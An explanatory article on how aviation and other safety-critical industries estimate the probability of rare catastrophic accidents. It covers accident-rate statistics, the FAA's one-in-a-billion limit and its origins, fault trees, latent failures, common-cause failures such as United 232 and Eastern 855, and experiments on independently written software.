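# Estimating Rare Catastrophic Accidents in Aviation and Other Safety-Critical Industries

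## What is a rare catastrophic accident, and what does its probability mean?

A rare catastrophic accident kills many people at once and happens so seldom that nobody can learn its frequency by counting alone. An airliner crash is the usual example, and a nuclear reactor meltdown is another. Industries still estimate the probability of such accidents because regulators must decide whether a new design is safe enough before anyone uses it.

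ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted ten fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 0.27 per million departures, and four on 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387 because of one crash. On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power and crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, or 67 percent of the year's deaths according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety body. Without that flight, 2025 would have had three fatal accidents and 127 deaths. The accident rate would fall only from 0.11 to 0.08 per million, but deaths per billion passengers would fall from 78 to about 26. In 2023, 72 people died, according to ICAO (2025), so the yearly death toll rose more than fivefold in two years.

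Even the number of fatal accidents depends on which accidents are included. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight in 2025, including charter flights and other commercial operations as well as scheduled ones. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers only larger jets and lists three. It leaves out the Air India crash because investigators have not yet determined the cause, and Boeing excludes accidents until they do. Its table therefore still shows that the 787 has never had a hull loss (an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair). Boeing added EgyptAir flight 804, lost in 2016, only recently, after an expert group reclassified it as a fire. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) also omits the Air India crash from its rates. The trade magazine Airways quotes a higher count from the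 Flight Safety Foundation, a dozen fatal airliner accidents, which is close to the average of 11.8 a year for 2020 to 2024 in the Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026).

| Count for 2025 | What it covers | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes | 4 | 387 |
| IATA | Commercial flights, aeroplanes of 5.7 tonnes or more | 8 | 394 on board |
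| Boeing | Jets over 27 tonnes, cause known | 3 | 83, of them 67 on board |
| Airbus | Jets for more than 40 passengers, cause known | 3 | 83 |
| Flight Safety Foundation, in Airways | Commercial airliners | 12 | over 400 on board, 33 on the ground |

All five can be right, because a rate is meaningful only with a definition of the event and of the flights on which it could have happened.

### Counted rates and calculated probabilities

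ICAO calculated its rate of 0.11 per million by dividing the number of accidents that happened by the number of flights that took place. A new aircraft has no accident record, so its maker's engineers estimate how often each part will fail, work out which combinations of failures would make it crash, and combine the estimates into a probability before the aircraft carries passengers.

In the rules for this calculation, a failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. It is catastrophic if it would cause multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines the "average probability per flight hour" of a failure condition in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It is the number of times manufacturers predict the condition will occur during the entire operating life of all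 aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they expect those aircraft to fly.

Much of the arithmetic depends on failures being independent. Two failures are independent when one occurring does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of the two probabilities, so two pumps that each fail independently on one flight in a thousand would fail together on one flight in a million. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure.

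Calculated failure probabilities and counted accident rates cover different things. Boeing counted three fatal accidents in 78.3 million flight hours, or about 40 per billion hours, while the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is on the order of one per billion. These figures don't conflict, because the limit applies to each failure condition separately and an aircraft has many. Accidents also have causes that the calculation leaves out. Of the 31 fatal accidents that Boeing lists for 2016 to 2025, only five are classified as the failure of a system, a component or an engine; the rest include loss of control, runway overruns and collisions. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew or maintenance errors. The analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly to a warning if the warning is recognizable and the required response does not overload them.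 The FAA also states in its guidance that these numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, so "one in a billion" should not be read as the chance of a crash.

### Rate, exposure and the chance of no accident

These estimates all use three quantities. Exposure, T, is the number of hours, flights, miles or uses over which a failure could have happened. The rate, usually written λ, is the number of events per unit of exposure. Their product, λT, is the expected number of events. IATA reports a rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. At that rate, the expected number of fatal accidents over the 38.7 million flights of 2025 is 6.9, and eight occurred. An expected number is an average over many imagined repetitions of the same year, so it need not be a whole number or match the count in any single year.

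If events strike independently and at a steady rate, the expected number also fixes the chance that nothing happens:

P(no event) = exp(−λT)

The formula follows from cutting the exposure into n small slices, each with a chance λT/n of an accident. The chance of no accident in any slice is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices shrink. The same reasoning gives the chance of exactly k accidents, (λT)^k exp(−λT)/k!, which is the Poisson distribution.

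If an airline makes 560,000 flights a year and has the IATA average fatal accident rate, its expected number of fatal accidents is 0.1 a year, and its chance of having none in a year is exp(−0.1), or about 90 percent. Over ten years, the expected number is 1 and the chance of having none is exp(−1), or about 37 percent. An airline with twice that accident rate would still have a chance of exp(−2), or about 14 percent, of having none in ten years, so a decade without a fatal accident is weak evidence that an airline is as safe as average.

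The assumptions behind the formula hold only roughly. Rates drift as fleets and procedures change, and a design fault present in every aircraft of a type can cause a second accident soon after the first.

### Per hour, per flight or per mile

The choice of unit can affect which activity looks most dangerous. The figures below give a traveller's chance of being killed on each of three invented trips, in deaths per ten million travellers.

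| Trip | Per trip | Per hour | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flight, 1 hour, 300 miles | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Long flight, 10 hours, 5,000 miles | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ferry, 5 hours, 100 miles | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

The long flight is the riskiest per trip, the short flight per hour, and the ferry per mile. Which measure is relevant depends on the person's situation. Someone choosing how to travel between two cities needs the risk per passenger mile, or better still the risk of that particular journey. Someone deciding whether to go at all needs the risk per trip, while the risk per hour suits a crew member who spends a working life in the air.

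The unit matters in aviation because risk is concentrated at the start and end of a flight. Boeing's figures for 2016 to 2025 show that landing takes about 1 percent of a 1.5-hour flight and accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents, while cruise takes 57 percent of the time and accounts for 10 percent. Per minute, that makes landing roughly 200 times as dangerous as cruise, though the ratio is imprecise because the 1 percent is rounded. An extra hour of cruise therefore adds little risk, so rates per hour and per mile both make long flights look safer than they are.

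Regulators have had to deal with the same effect in calculated probabilities. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA wants manufacturers to meet the limit per flight, because averaging over hours of harmless cruising would lower the calculated probability. Using an average flight length can also hide risk on longer flights. A slow fluid leak may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one, so the FAA asks for a better model than the average flight in such cases.

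Measures of harm to people also differ in whether they weight a crash by the size of the aircraft. ICAO's deaths per billion passengers does, while IATA's "fatality risk" uses the share of people on board who died, so losing everyone on a small turboprop counts as much as losing everyone on a full wide-body jet. IATA's measure rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, even though its count of fatal accidents rose only from seven to eight.

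### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

ICAO describes the fall from ten fatal accidents to four, a 60 percent drop in the rate, as the strongest safety improvement of 2025. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but it is also compatible with no change in risk. The two years had nearly equal traffic, so if the true risk per flight had stayed the same, each of the fourteen accidents would have been about equally likely to fall in either year. A split at least as uneven as ten to four would then occur about 18 percent of the time.

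This is chance variation, the scatter that remains even when the rate is known exactly. Lack of knowledge is a separate source of uncertainty, since the rate may not be known exactly or the reasoning that produced it may be wrong. Engineers often call these two kinds aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't make next year's count predictable.

Four accidents in 38 million flights are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any steady rate from about 0.03 to 0.27 per million flights. Sometimes the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. At the five-year average rate, the chance of one or no fatal accidents in a year is only about 1 percent. Either 2023 was remarkably lucky or the underlying rate changes from year to year,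 and three counts are too few to show which.

The standard remedy is to pool data from several years. Airbus warns that one year may not reflect the long-term trend and bases its rates on a ten-year moving average. But a long average partly reflects conditions that no longer exist. According to IATA, the industry went from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so an average over the whole period would overstate the recent accident rate and understate the earlier one.

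For calculated probabilities, lack of knowledge is a larger concern than chance. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates. It therefore uses the words "on the order of" in its limits, and can accept a result up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. It also asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions about how parts fail, how long a fault can go unnoticed and whether failures are independent. A mistake in one of these assumptions affects the estimate for every aircraft of the type, so it does not average out over a large fleet as chance variation does.

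### Tail risk

Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely but very harmful. The expected harm of an activity is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm, so a very unlikely outcome can still contribute the most to the total if its harm is large enough.

An industry might have ordinary accidents that kill ten people a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that would kill 50,000. The possible disaster adds 50 expected deaths a year, so the true average is 60. Over fifty years, the expected number of disasters is 0.05, so by the Poisson formula the chance that the records contain none is exp(−0.05), or about 95 percent. If they contain none, an analyst who divides deaths by years will see reassuringly steady data and report ten deaths a year, a sixth of the true average.

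Airline accidents show a mild form of this. According to IATA, two of the eight fatal accidents in 2025 accounted for over 77 percent of that year's deaths on board. But a crash can kill only the people on board and those the aircraft hits, so the worst case is within a few multiples of what has already happened, and a decade of records normally includes several bad crashes. Where the worst case is far worse than anything on record, averaging over a longer period helps only if the period is something like the thousand years between disasters. If the disaster happens within the fifty years, the same analyst will report 1,010 deaths a year, about seventeen times the true figure.

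## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion limit come from, and how is it shown to be met?

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators started from an accident rate and scaled it down twice, by a round number each time. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same value for new airliners.

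Earlier rules told designers what to build. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Such rules worked while systems were simple and separate. In the early 1960s, automatic landing linked so many systems that its safety was no longer obvious. Regulators began to specify a level of safety and required designers to show by analysis and tests that they had reached it.

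According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority reasoned as follows:

1. A severe accident from any cause happens about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10 percent of these accidents result from the design of aircraft systems, so accidents of this kind should happen less than once per ten million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each may use a hundredth of that allowance.

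10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The third step, giving each catastrophic failure condition a fixed share of the one-in-ten-million limit, was added later. The Concorde standard applied the limit to all these conditions together. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical, so they introduced the fixed shares in their general requirements for civil aircraft.

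### The assumptions behind the number

Vincent gives a different starting rate, roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per ten million hours, so he presents the target of one per ten million as a deliberate improvement. In the FAA's version, the target only keeps system failures at their existing share of accidents. The starting rates may differ because one counts "severe" accidents and the other counts all accidents, but neither source gives the data.

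Both rates are now far out of date. Boeing's 2025 rate of about 0.04 fatal accidents per million hours is 25 times lower than the rate assumed for Concorde. Repeating the derivation with that figure would give a limit of 4 in 100 billion. The FAA has kept the old value because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, together they would occur 100 times per billion hours. That is more than twice Boeing's 2025 rate for fatal accidents from all causes, so airliners in service must have far fewer of these failures than the limits would allow.

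The 10 percent share has remained reasonably accurate. In Boeing's data, five of 31 fatal accidents, or 16 percent, were system, component or engine failures. With so few accidents, the true share could be from about 5 to 34 percent. The two shares also cover different categories of failure, since some engine failures fall under separate rules.

The figure of 100 conditions is the weakest of the three. Regulators assumed it to avoid adding up the hazards, and the count depends on how finely an analyst divides them. Vincent notes that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft. His examples are unrecoverable loss of control and the loss of all cockpit displays when pilots are flying on instruments. An analyst who splits loss of control into twenty conditions gives each its own allowance of one in a billion, so the total allowance becomes twenty in a billion. The current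 rule limits the probability of each condition but not their sum.

Whether a failure condition at the limit is likely to occur also depends on fleet size. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit then has an expected count of 0.09 and about a 9 percent chance of occurring at least once. For a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, the expected count is 0.9 and the chance rises to 59 percent, so a condition can meet the numerical limit and still be more likely than not to occur.

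### Severity classes and the ban on single failures

The FAA gives less severe failure conditions looser limits. A condition with no effect on safety has no limit at all.

| Class | Typical effects | How often it may occur | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft ("probable") | 1 in 1,000 |
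| Major | Significantly smaller margins, passengers in distress or possibly injured | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft ("remote") | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of people other than the flight crew seriously hurt or killed | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type ("extremely remote") | 1 in 10 million |
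| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type ("extremely improbable") | 1 in a billion |

Manufacturers do not have to calculate a probability for minor conditions, because the FAA regards ordinary industry practice as good enough.

Each step from minor to catastrophic tightens the limit a hundredfold, so the choice of class can matter more than any refinement of the calculation. The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic is imprecise. While the FAA was preparing the current rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), Canada's regulator asked it to treat any death as catastrophic. The FAA declined because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and from European guidance. It also dropped a draft note that defined a "small number" of deaths as one, after manufacturers objected. Its guidance defines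 "multiple fatalities" as two or more, so the wording of the two classes overlaps. Manufacturers have set the boundary differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the number of people on board.

Aircraft designs must meet the numerical limit for catastrophic failures, and they must also ensure that no single failure can cause one. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. If one valve could bring down the aircraft, the design would be unacceptable even if the valve's estimated failure rate were one in a trillion.

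The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is older than the one-in-a-billion limit. The Concorde standard had no probability limit for an individual catastrophic condition, because it was based on the principle that no single failure should be able to cause one. The rule also means that safety never depends on one estimated failure rate, which could be wrong.

The limit does not apply to every failure. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but the FAA does not allow probability calculations in that argument. Other rules cover jammed flight controls, propeller debris and engine rotors that burst through their casing. Emergency lighting and some escape equipment are also exempt, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA considers its probability impossible to determine. The agency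 prescribes design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead.

### From functions to failures

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft and its systems must do, consider how each function could be lost or go wrong, and assign each failure a severity class. They do this early in the design because the class determines how much redundancy the system will need. They must also consider combinations, since failure conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. Much of this depends on judgment, including assumptions about whether pilots will notice a problem and respond correctly.

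The next two methods trace failures through the same design in opposite directions. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start with the parts, listing the ways each can fail and tracing the effects up to the system and the aircraft. A position sensor might stop sending a signal, send a frozen value or send a wrong one, and each failure could have a different effect.

The FAA says it is not practical to do this for every element of a modern microcircuit. Engineers therefore often analyse blocks by function and compensate with cautious assumptions, for example that every failure of a block has the worst effect under study. They also tend to list only the dominant ways a part can fail and can miss obscure ones. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to detect a fault.

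A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. Engineers connect the levels with two kinds of gate. An OR gate means any one input is enough to cause the event above it, so the probabilities of rare independent failures approximately add. An AND gate means all the inputs must occur, so the probabilities of independent failures multiply.

### A worked fault tree

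In a hypothetical example, a control function has two channels, A and B, and either can do the job alone. Losing both is catastrophic. Each channel needs its own sensor, computer and power supply. The average flight lasts five hours.

- Function lost: channel A fails AND channel B fails
  - Channel A fails: sensor (4 per million hours) OR computer (5 per million hours) OR power supply (1 per million hours)
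  - Channel B fails: the same three failures, at the same rates

The OR gates give each channel a failure rate of 10 per million hours, or 1 in 100,000. If mechanics or an automatic test confirm before every flight that both channels work, the calculation has three steps:

1. The chance that a given channel fails during the flight is 5 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 20,000.
2. The chance that both fail is 1/20,000 × 1/20,000, or 2.5 in a billion per flight.
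3. Dividing by five hours gives 0.5 in a billion per flight hour, which is half the limit.

The tree contains nine pairs of failures that would cause the loss, such as sensor A with computer B. Engineers call each pair a minimal cut set, meaning a combination of failures just sufficient to cause the top event. Listing the cut sets is useful even without probabilities, because a cut set with only one member is a forbidden single failure.

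Suppose the designer adds a switch that selects between the channels, and a fault in the switch would disable both. The switch makes the design unacceptable even if its failure rate is 0.1 failures per billion hours, which would bring the total to 0.6 per billion.

### Failures that nobody notices

The result depends heavily on the check before every flight. Suppose channel B is a standby that can fail without warning (a latent failure), and mechanics test it only every 500 hours, or once every 100 flights. Channel A still has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing on each flight, but B may have failed on any flight since its last test.

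The chance that B has failed rises from 1 in 20,000 by the end of the first flight to 1 in 200 by the end of the hundredth. Its average over the 100 flights is about 1 in 400. Multiplying this by A's chance of 1 in 20,000 and dividing by five hours gives about 25 in a billion per flight hour. This average risk is fifty times higher than before, even though the parts are just as reliable.

| Time between tests of channel B | Chance that B has failed by the last flight before the test | Average probability of losing both, per billion flight hours |
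|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (every flight) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 15 hours | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| 55 hours | 1 in 1,800 | 3 |
| 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 5.3 |
| 500 hours | 1 in 200 | 25 |

A test every 15 hours would just meet the limit. A test every 55 hours gives three in a billion, which the FAA can still accept as "on the order of" one in a billion.

The calculation follows the agency's description in words: work out the probability for each flight, add the results and divide by the number of flights. The formula the agency printed for latent failures in 2024 does not match the sentence that introduces it. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an unsigned technical critique, correctly points out that the formula has lost its summation sign, so it divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights.

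The error could make a design appear to pass when its average risk is 25 times the limit. For the last flight before the 500-hour test, the printed formula gives 0.5 in a billion, the same result as for a test before every flight.

MathPages also explains why the failure rate alone cannot describe this risk. Suppose a latent fault that leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find it after 10 flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state. If they find it after 10,000 flights, it makes 70,000. The fault arises at the same rate in both cases, but the exposure is a thousand times greater in the second.

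A second objection concerns the limit for failures that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. The FAA converts the probability per flight to an hourly figure by dividing it by one hour instead of the average flight time, which makes the limit five times stricter for five-hour flights. MathPages argues that this makes no sense, because the chance of a catastrophe on a flight is the same whether the risk is spread over five hours or concentrated in the last few minutes. That is correct for the risk per flight, and the FAA's rule does treat two failures differently even if they are equally likely to destroy the aircraft.

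### The 2024 rule on latent failures

A fleet can meet the limit on average while some of its aircraft are at higher risk. If a backup has failed unnoticed on one aircraft in ten, and the main part fails once in 100 million hours, the average is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which meets the limit. But on a tenth of the fleet, a single further failure would be catastrophic. According to the FAA, its regulations did not, until 2024, prevent the certification of an aircraft with a latent (unnoticed) failure that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic accident in combination with one other failure. The agency says that weak standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents.

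The new rule took effect on 26 September 2024. It covers "significant" latent failures, which are those that could combine with one or more other failures or events to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures as far as practical and otherwise minimize how long they can go unnoticed. This requirement does not apply if the system would meet its limits even with the latent failure already present.

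Stricter requirements apply where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- once any one latent failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", or on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

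These conditions apply in addition to the one-in-a-billion limit. In the two-channel example, testing channel B every 100 hours would satisfy the 1 in 1,000 condition, and channel A's failure rate would satisfy the "remote" condition. But the average of 5.3 in a billion would still be too high, so the older limit is stricter here.

Conversely, a system can meet the limit as a whole and still fail the new rule, as the FAA's own worked example shows. The example lists seven combinations of failures for an aircraft with flights of 2.5 hours. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the limit. One combination fails the new rule because mechanics check for a latent fault only every 1,000 hours, and the probability of that fault reaches 1 in 250. Another fails because the active part breaks down twice per 100,000 hours,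 which is too often to leave it as the only protection.

A working group of the FAA's advisory committee finished its recommendations for the rule in 2010, but EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, did not adopt them until January 2020. The FAA initially proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 criterion to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover failures that are dangerous only in combination with three or four others. The FAA therefore kept the criterion as a requirement only for the two-failure case. For other latent failures, meeting it is one accepted way to show that the failure would stay hidden for a short enough time.

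The preferred remedy is a monitor that alerts the crew as soon as the part fails. The FAA calls periodic checks by mechanics or crew undesirable where reliable monitoring is possible. If a design depends on such a check, the manufacturer may have to make it a mandatory maintenance task for every operator. More frequent checks are not always safer, because mechanics have more chances to make a mistake when they do a complicated task at the airport gate. The FAA can accept a longer interval between checks if the work is better done in a maintenance facility.

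### When failures depend on order or on each other

A simple fault tree treats failures as independent and ignores their order. Where this is too crude, engineers can use a Markov model, which describes the system as a set of states with rates of moving between them. For the two channels, the states are "both working", "one failed" and "both failed". If each channel fails at rate λ, the system leaves the first state at rate 2λ, because either channel can fail, and leaves the second at rate λ. Over a short flight of length t, the chance of reaching the third state is about:

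2λ × λ × t²/2 = λ²t²

For λ = 1/100,000 per hour and t = 5 hours, this is 2.5 in a billion per flight, the same as in the fault tree. Suppose the surviving channel has to carry the whole load and so fails twice as often. The second rate becomes 2λ, and the probability doubles to 5 in a billion per flight, or 1 in a billion per flight hour. Multiplying the original failure rates in the fault tree would have missed this increase. The FAA recommends Markov models where a fault tree is hard to use, but warns that they are often more complicated, especially for systems with many states.

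Neither method can establish that the channels are independent in the first place. Engineers look for shared weaknesses in three further studies:

- **Zonal safety analysis** covers equipment installed close together, where a fault in one item could damage its neighbours.
- **Particular risk analysis** covers outside events such as fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre.
- **Common mode analysis** covers errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every channel.

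If these studies cannot show that two failures are independent, the ban on catastrophic single failures applies to the pair.

### How far the FAA relies on the calculation

The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure condition is extremely improbable. Even a result below one in a billion is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. But a manufacturer may need no calculation for a very simple, conventional system with a good service record. The agency says the probabilities are meant to support engineering judgment, not replace it.

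One reason is the quality of the data. Engineers normally assume that each part fails at a constant rate, which is reasonable only if the manufacturer removes early defects and operators replace parts before they wear out. Even common events can be hard to quantify. The FAA's list of accepted probabilities gives two values for how often an aircraft gets into a condition that requires a stall warning. One is 1 in 100 flights, attributed to observation in service. The other, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is 4 in a million flights, which is 2,500 times lower.

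If flying without that warning when it was needed were catastrophic, and the limit were one in a billion per flight, the choice between these values would determine how reliable the warning system had to be. The system could be out of action on at most 1 flight in 10 million using the first value, or 1 in 4,000 using the second.

The agency can tolerate a factor of three for hazardous conditions, as it can for catastrophic ones, and a factor of two for major conditions. It may allow more, case by case, for very small probabilities. This allowance covers modest errors in failure rates, but it would not cover a wrong choice between the two stall-warning figures or an unnoticed shared cause. When manufacturers cannot validate an assumption, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design, or for evidence that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong.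 The probability calculations also leave out mistakes in design and software, which manufacturers try to prevent through controlled development and review.

Operating data could correct some of these assumptions, but Vincent wrote in 2021 that no systematic process checked them over the whole life of an aircraft type. Investigators may reopen the original assessment after an accident or incident. Vincent proposes continuously comparing its assumptions with operating data, which newer aircraft can supply cheaply. The FAA's 2024 guidance on these calculations mentions follow-up in service mainly as a way to relax cautious assumptions, for example by lengthening the time between checks. Data showing that a part fails more often than assumed would matter more for safety.

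## Why do backup systems fail together more often than calculated?

Backup systems fail together more often than calculated because engineers multiply their failure probabilities, and multiplying is correct only when the failures are independent. A single fire, design flaw or maintenance mistake can disable a part and its backup together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even if only a small share of failures have a common cause, they can disable both parts more often than independent failures that happen to coincide.

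In the earlier two-channel example, each channel fails 10 times per million hours, and independent failures would disable both 0.5 times per billion flight hours. If 1 percent of each channel's failures came from a cause that disables both, these shared failures would occur 100 times per billion flight hours. That is 200 times the independent rate and 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

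### The beta-factor model

This calculation is known as the beta-factor model. The factor β is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. If each channel fails at rate λ and a flight lasts t hours, the hourly rate of losing both is about:

βλ + (1 − β)²λ²t

The second term, for independent failures, is tiny because it multiplies two small probabilities. The first term, for shared failures, contains only one failure rate. If β stays the same, reducing each channel's failure rate to a tenth therefore cuts the independent term a hundredfold but the shared term only tenfold.

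| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Loss of both of two channels, per billion flight hours | Loss of all of three channels, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.000025 |
| 0.005% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third channel makes the system 20,000 times safer if all failures are independent, but hardly helps if 0.1 percent of them have a common cause. To meet the limit with two channels, no more than one failure in 20,000 may have a common cause. The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. More detailed versions allow for causes that disable only some channels, but they require more data on rare events.

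### Three hydraulic systems and three engines

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a three-engined DC-10, broke apart in cruise. Fragments of its fan disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and the aircraft crashed during an attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa. *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that 111 of the 296 people on board died.

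The aircraft's three hydraulic systems had separate pumps and fluid reservoirs, and power sources of different designs, according to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in regulation. But debris from the fan disk could reach all three in the tail section, according to *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, the FAA's page of lessons from the accident. The NTSB (1990) traced the disk's break-up to a fatigue crack that the airline's inspectors had missed. The chance of losing all three systems therefore depended on the chance of a fan disk bursting beside them, however reliable the pumps were.

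Pilots had no training for this emergency. Downer reports that the industry had ruled it out, reasoning that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude it could not happen. The FAA's guidance still contains almost the same test.

A maintenance error caused the other case. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines flight 855, a three-engined Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. The night before, two mechanics had replaced a magnetic plug in the oil system of each engine. The plug, called a chip detector, collects metal particles that warn of engine damage. It needs rubber O-rings to keep the oil in, but the mechanics installed all three plugs without them.

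The NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) explains how two mechanics made the same mistake on three engines. They usually took detectors, which had seals already fitted, from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them took three from the stockroom. These came in sealed packages tagged as serviceable, and neither mechanic checked for seals. They then turned each engine with its starter for about ten seconds and saw no leaks.

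The crew shut down one engine because of low oil pressure and turned back. When the gauges for all three engines showed no oil, the captain suspected the gauges were wrong, because he put the chance of losing the oil in every engine at "one in millions". Then the other two engines failed. The aircraft glided for five minutes, from about 13,000 feet to 4,000, before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down first. They landed on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

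Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. The NTSB lists 12 earlier incidents of missing or badly fitted detectors and missing or faulty seals, or roughly one per 10,000 changes. If errors on the three engines were independent, all three would go wrong in about one overnight service in a trillion. A triple error happened within roughly 33,000 services. Some errors probably went unrecorded, but even ten times as many would raise the chance of a triple error to only one in a billion per service.

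The crew relied on the same assumption of independence used in the calculation, so they distrusted correct readings. According to Downer, airlines had even trained pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault, until volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean in 1982. That crew also restarted engines and landed.

### Separately written programs

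Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in specification, design or coding, and a second copy contains the same mistakes. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The main computer and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket went off course and broke up.

The usual proposal for avoiding this is N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without contacting each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method is expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because large language models can produce code cheaply, although copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

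*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million.

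The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some pairs were much worse than average. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. In these tests, the Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one, even though the students who wrote them worked at universities on opposite sides of the country.

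About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and several students overlooked one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Most of the students had little professional experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments by other groups also found more shared failures than independence predicts. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude from the experiments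 that separate versions improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers working separately can make the same mistake because they learned from the same books or misread the same specification. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that their versions of a program can fail together even without such a link, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

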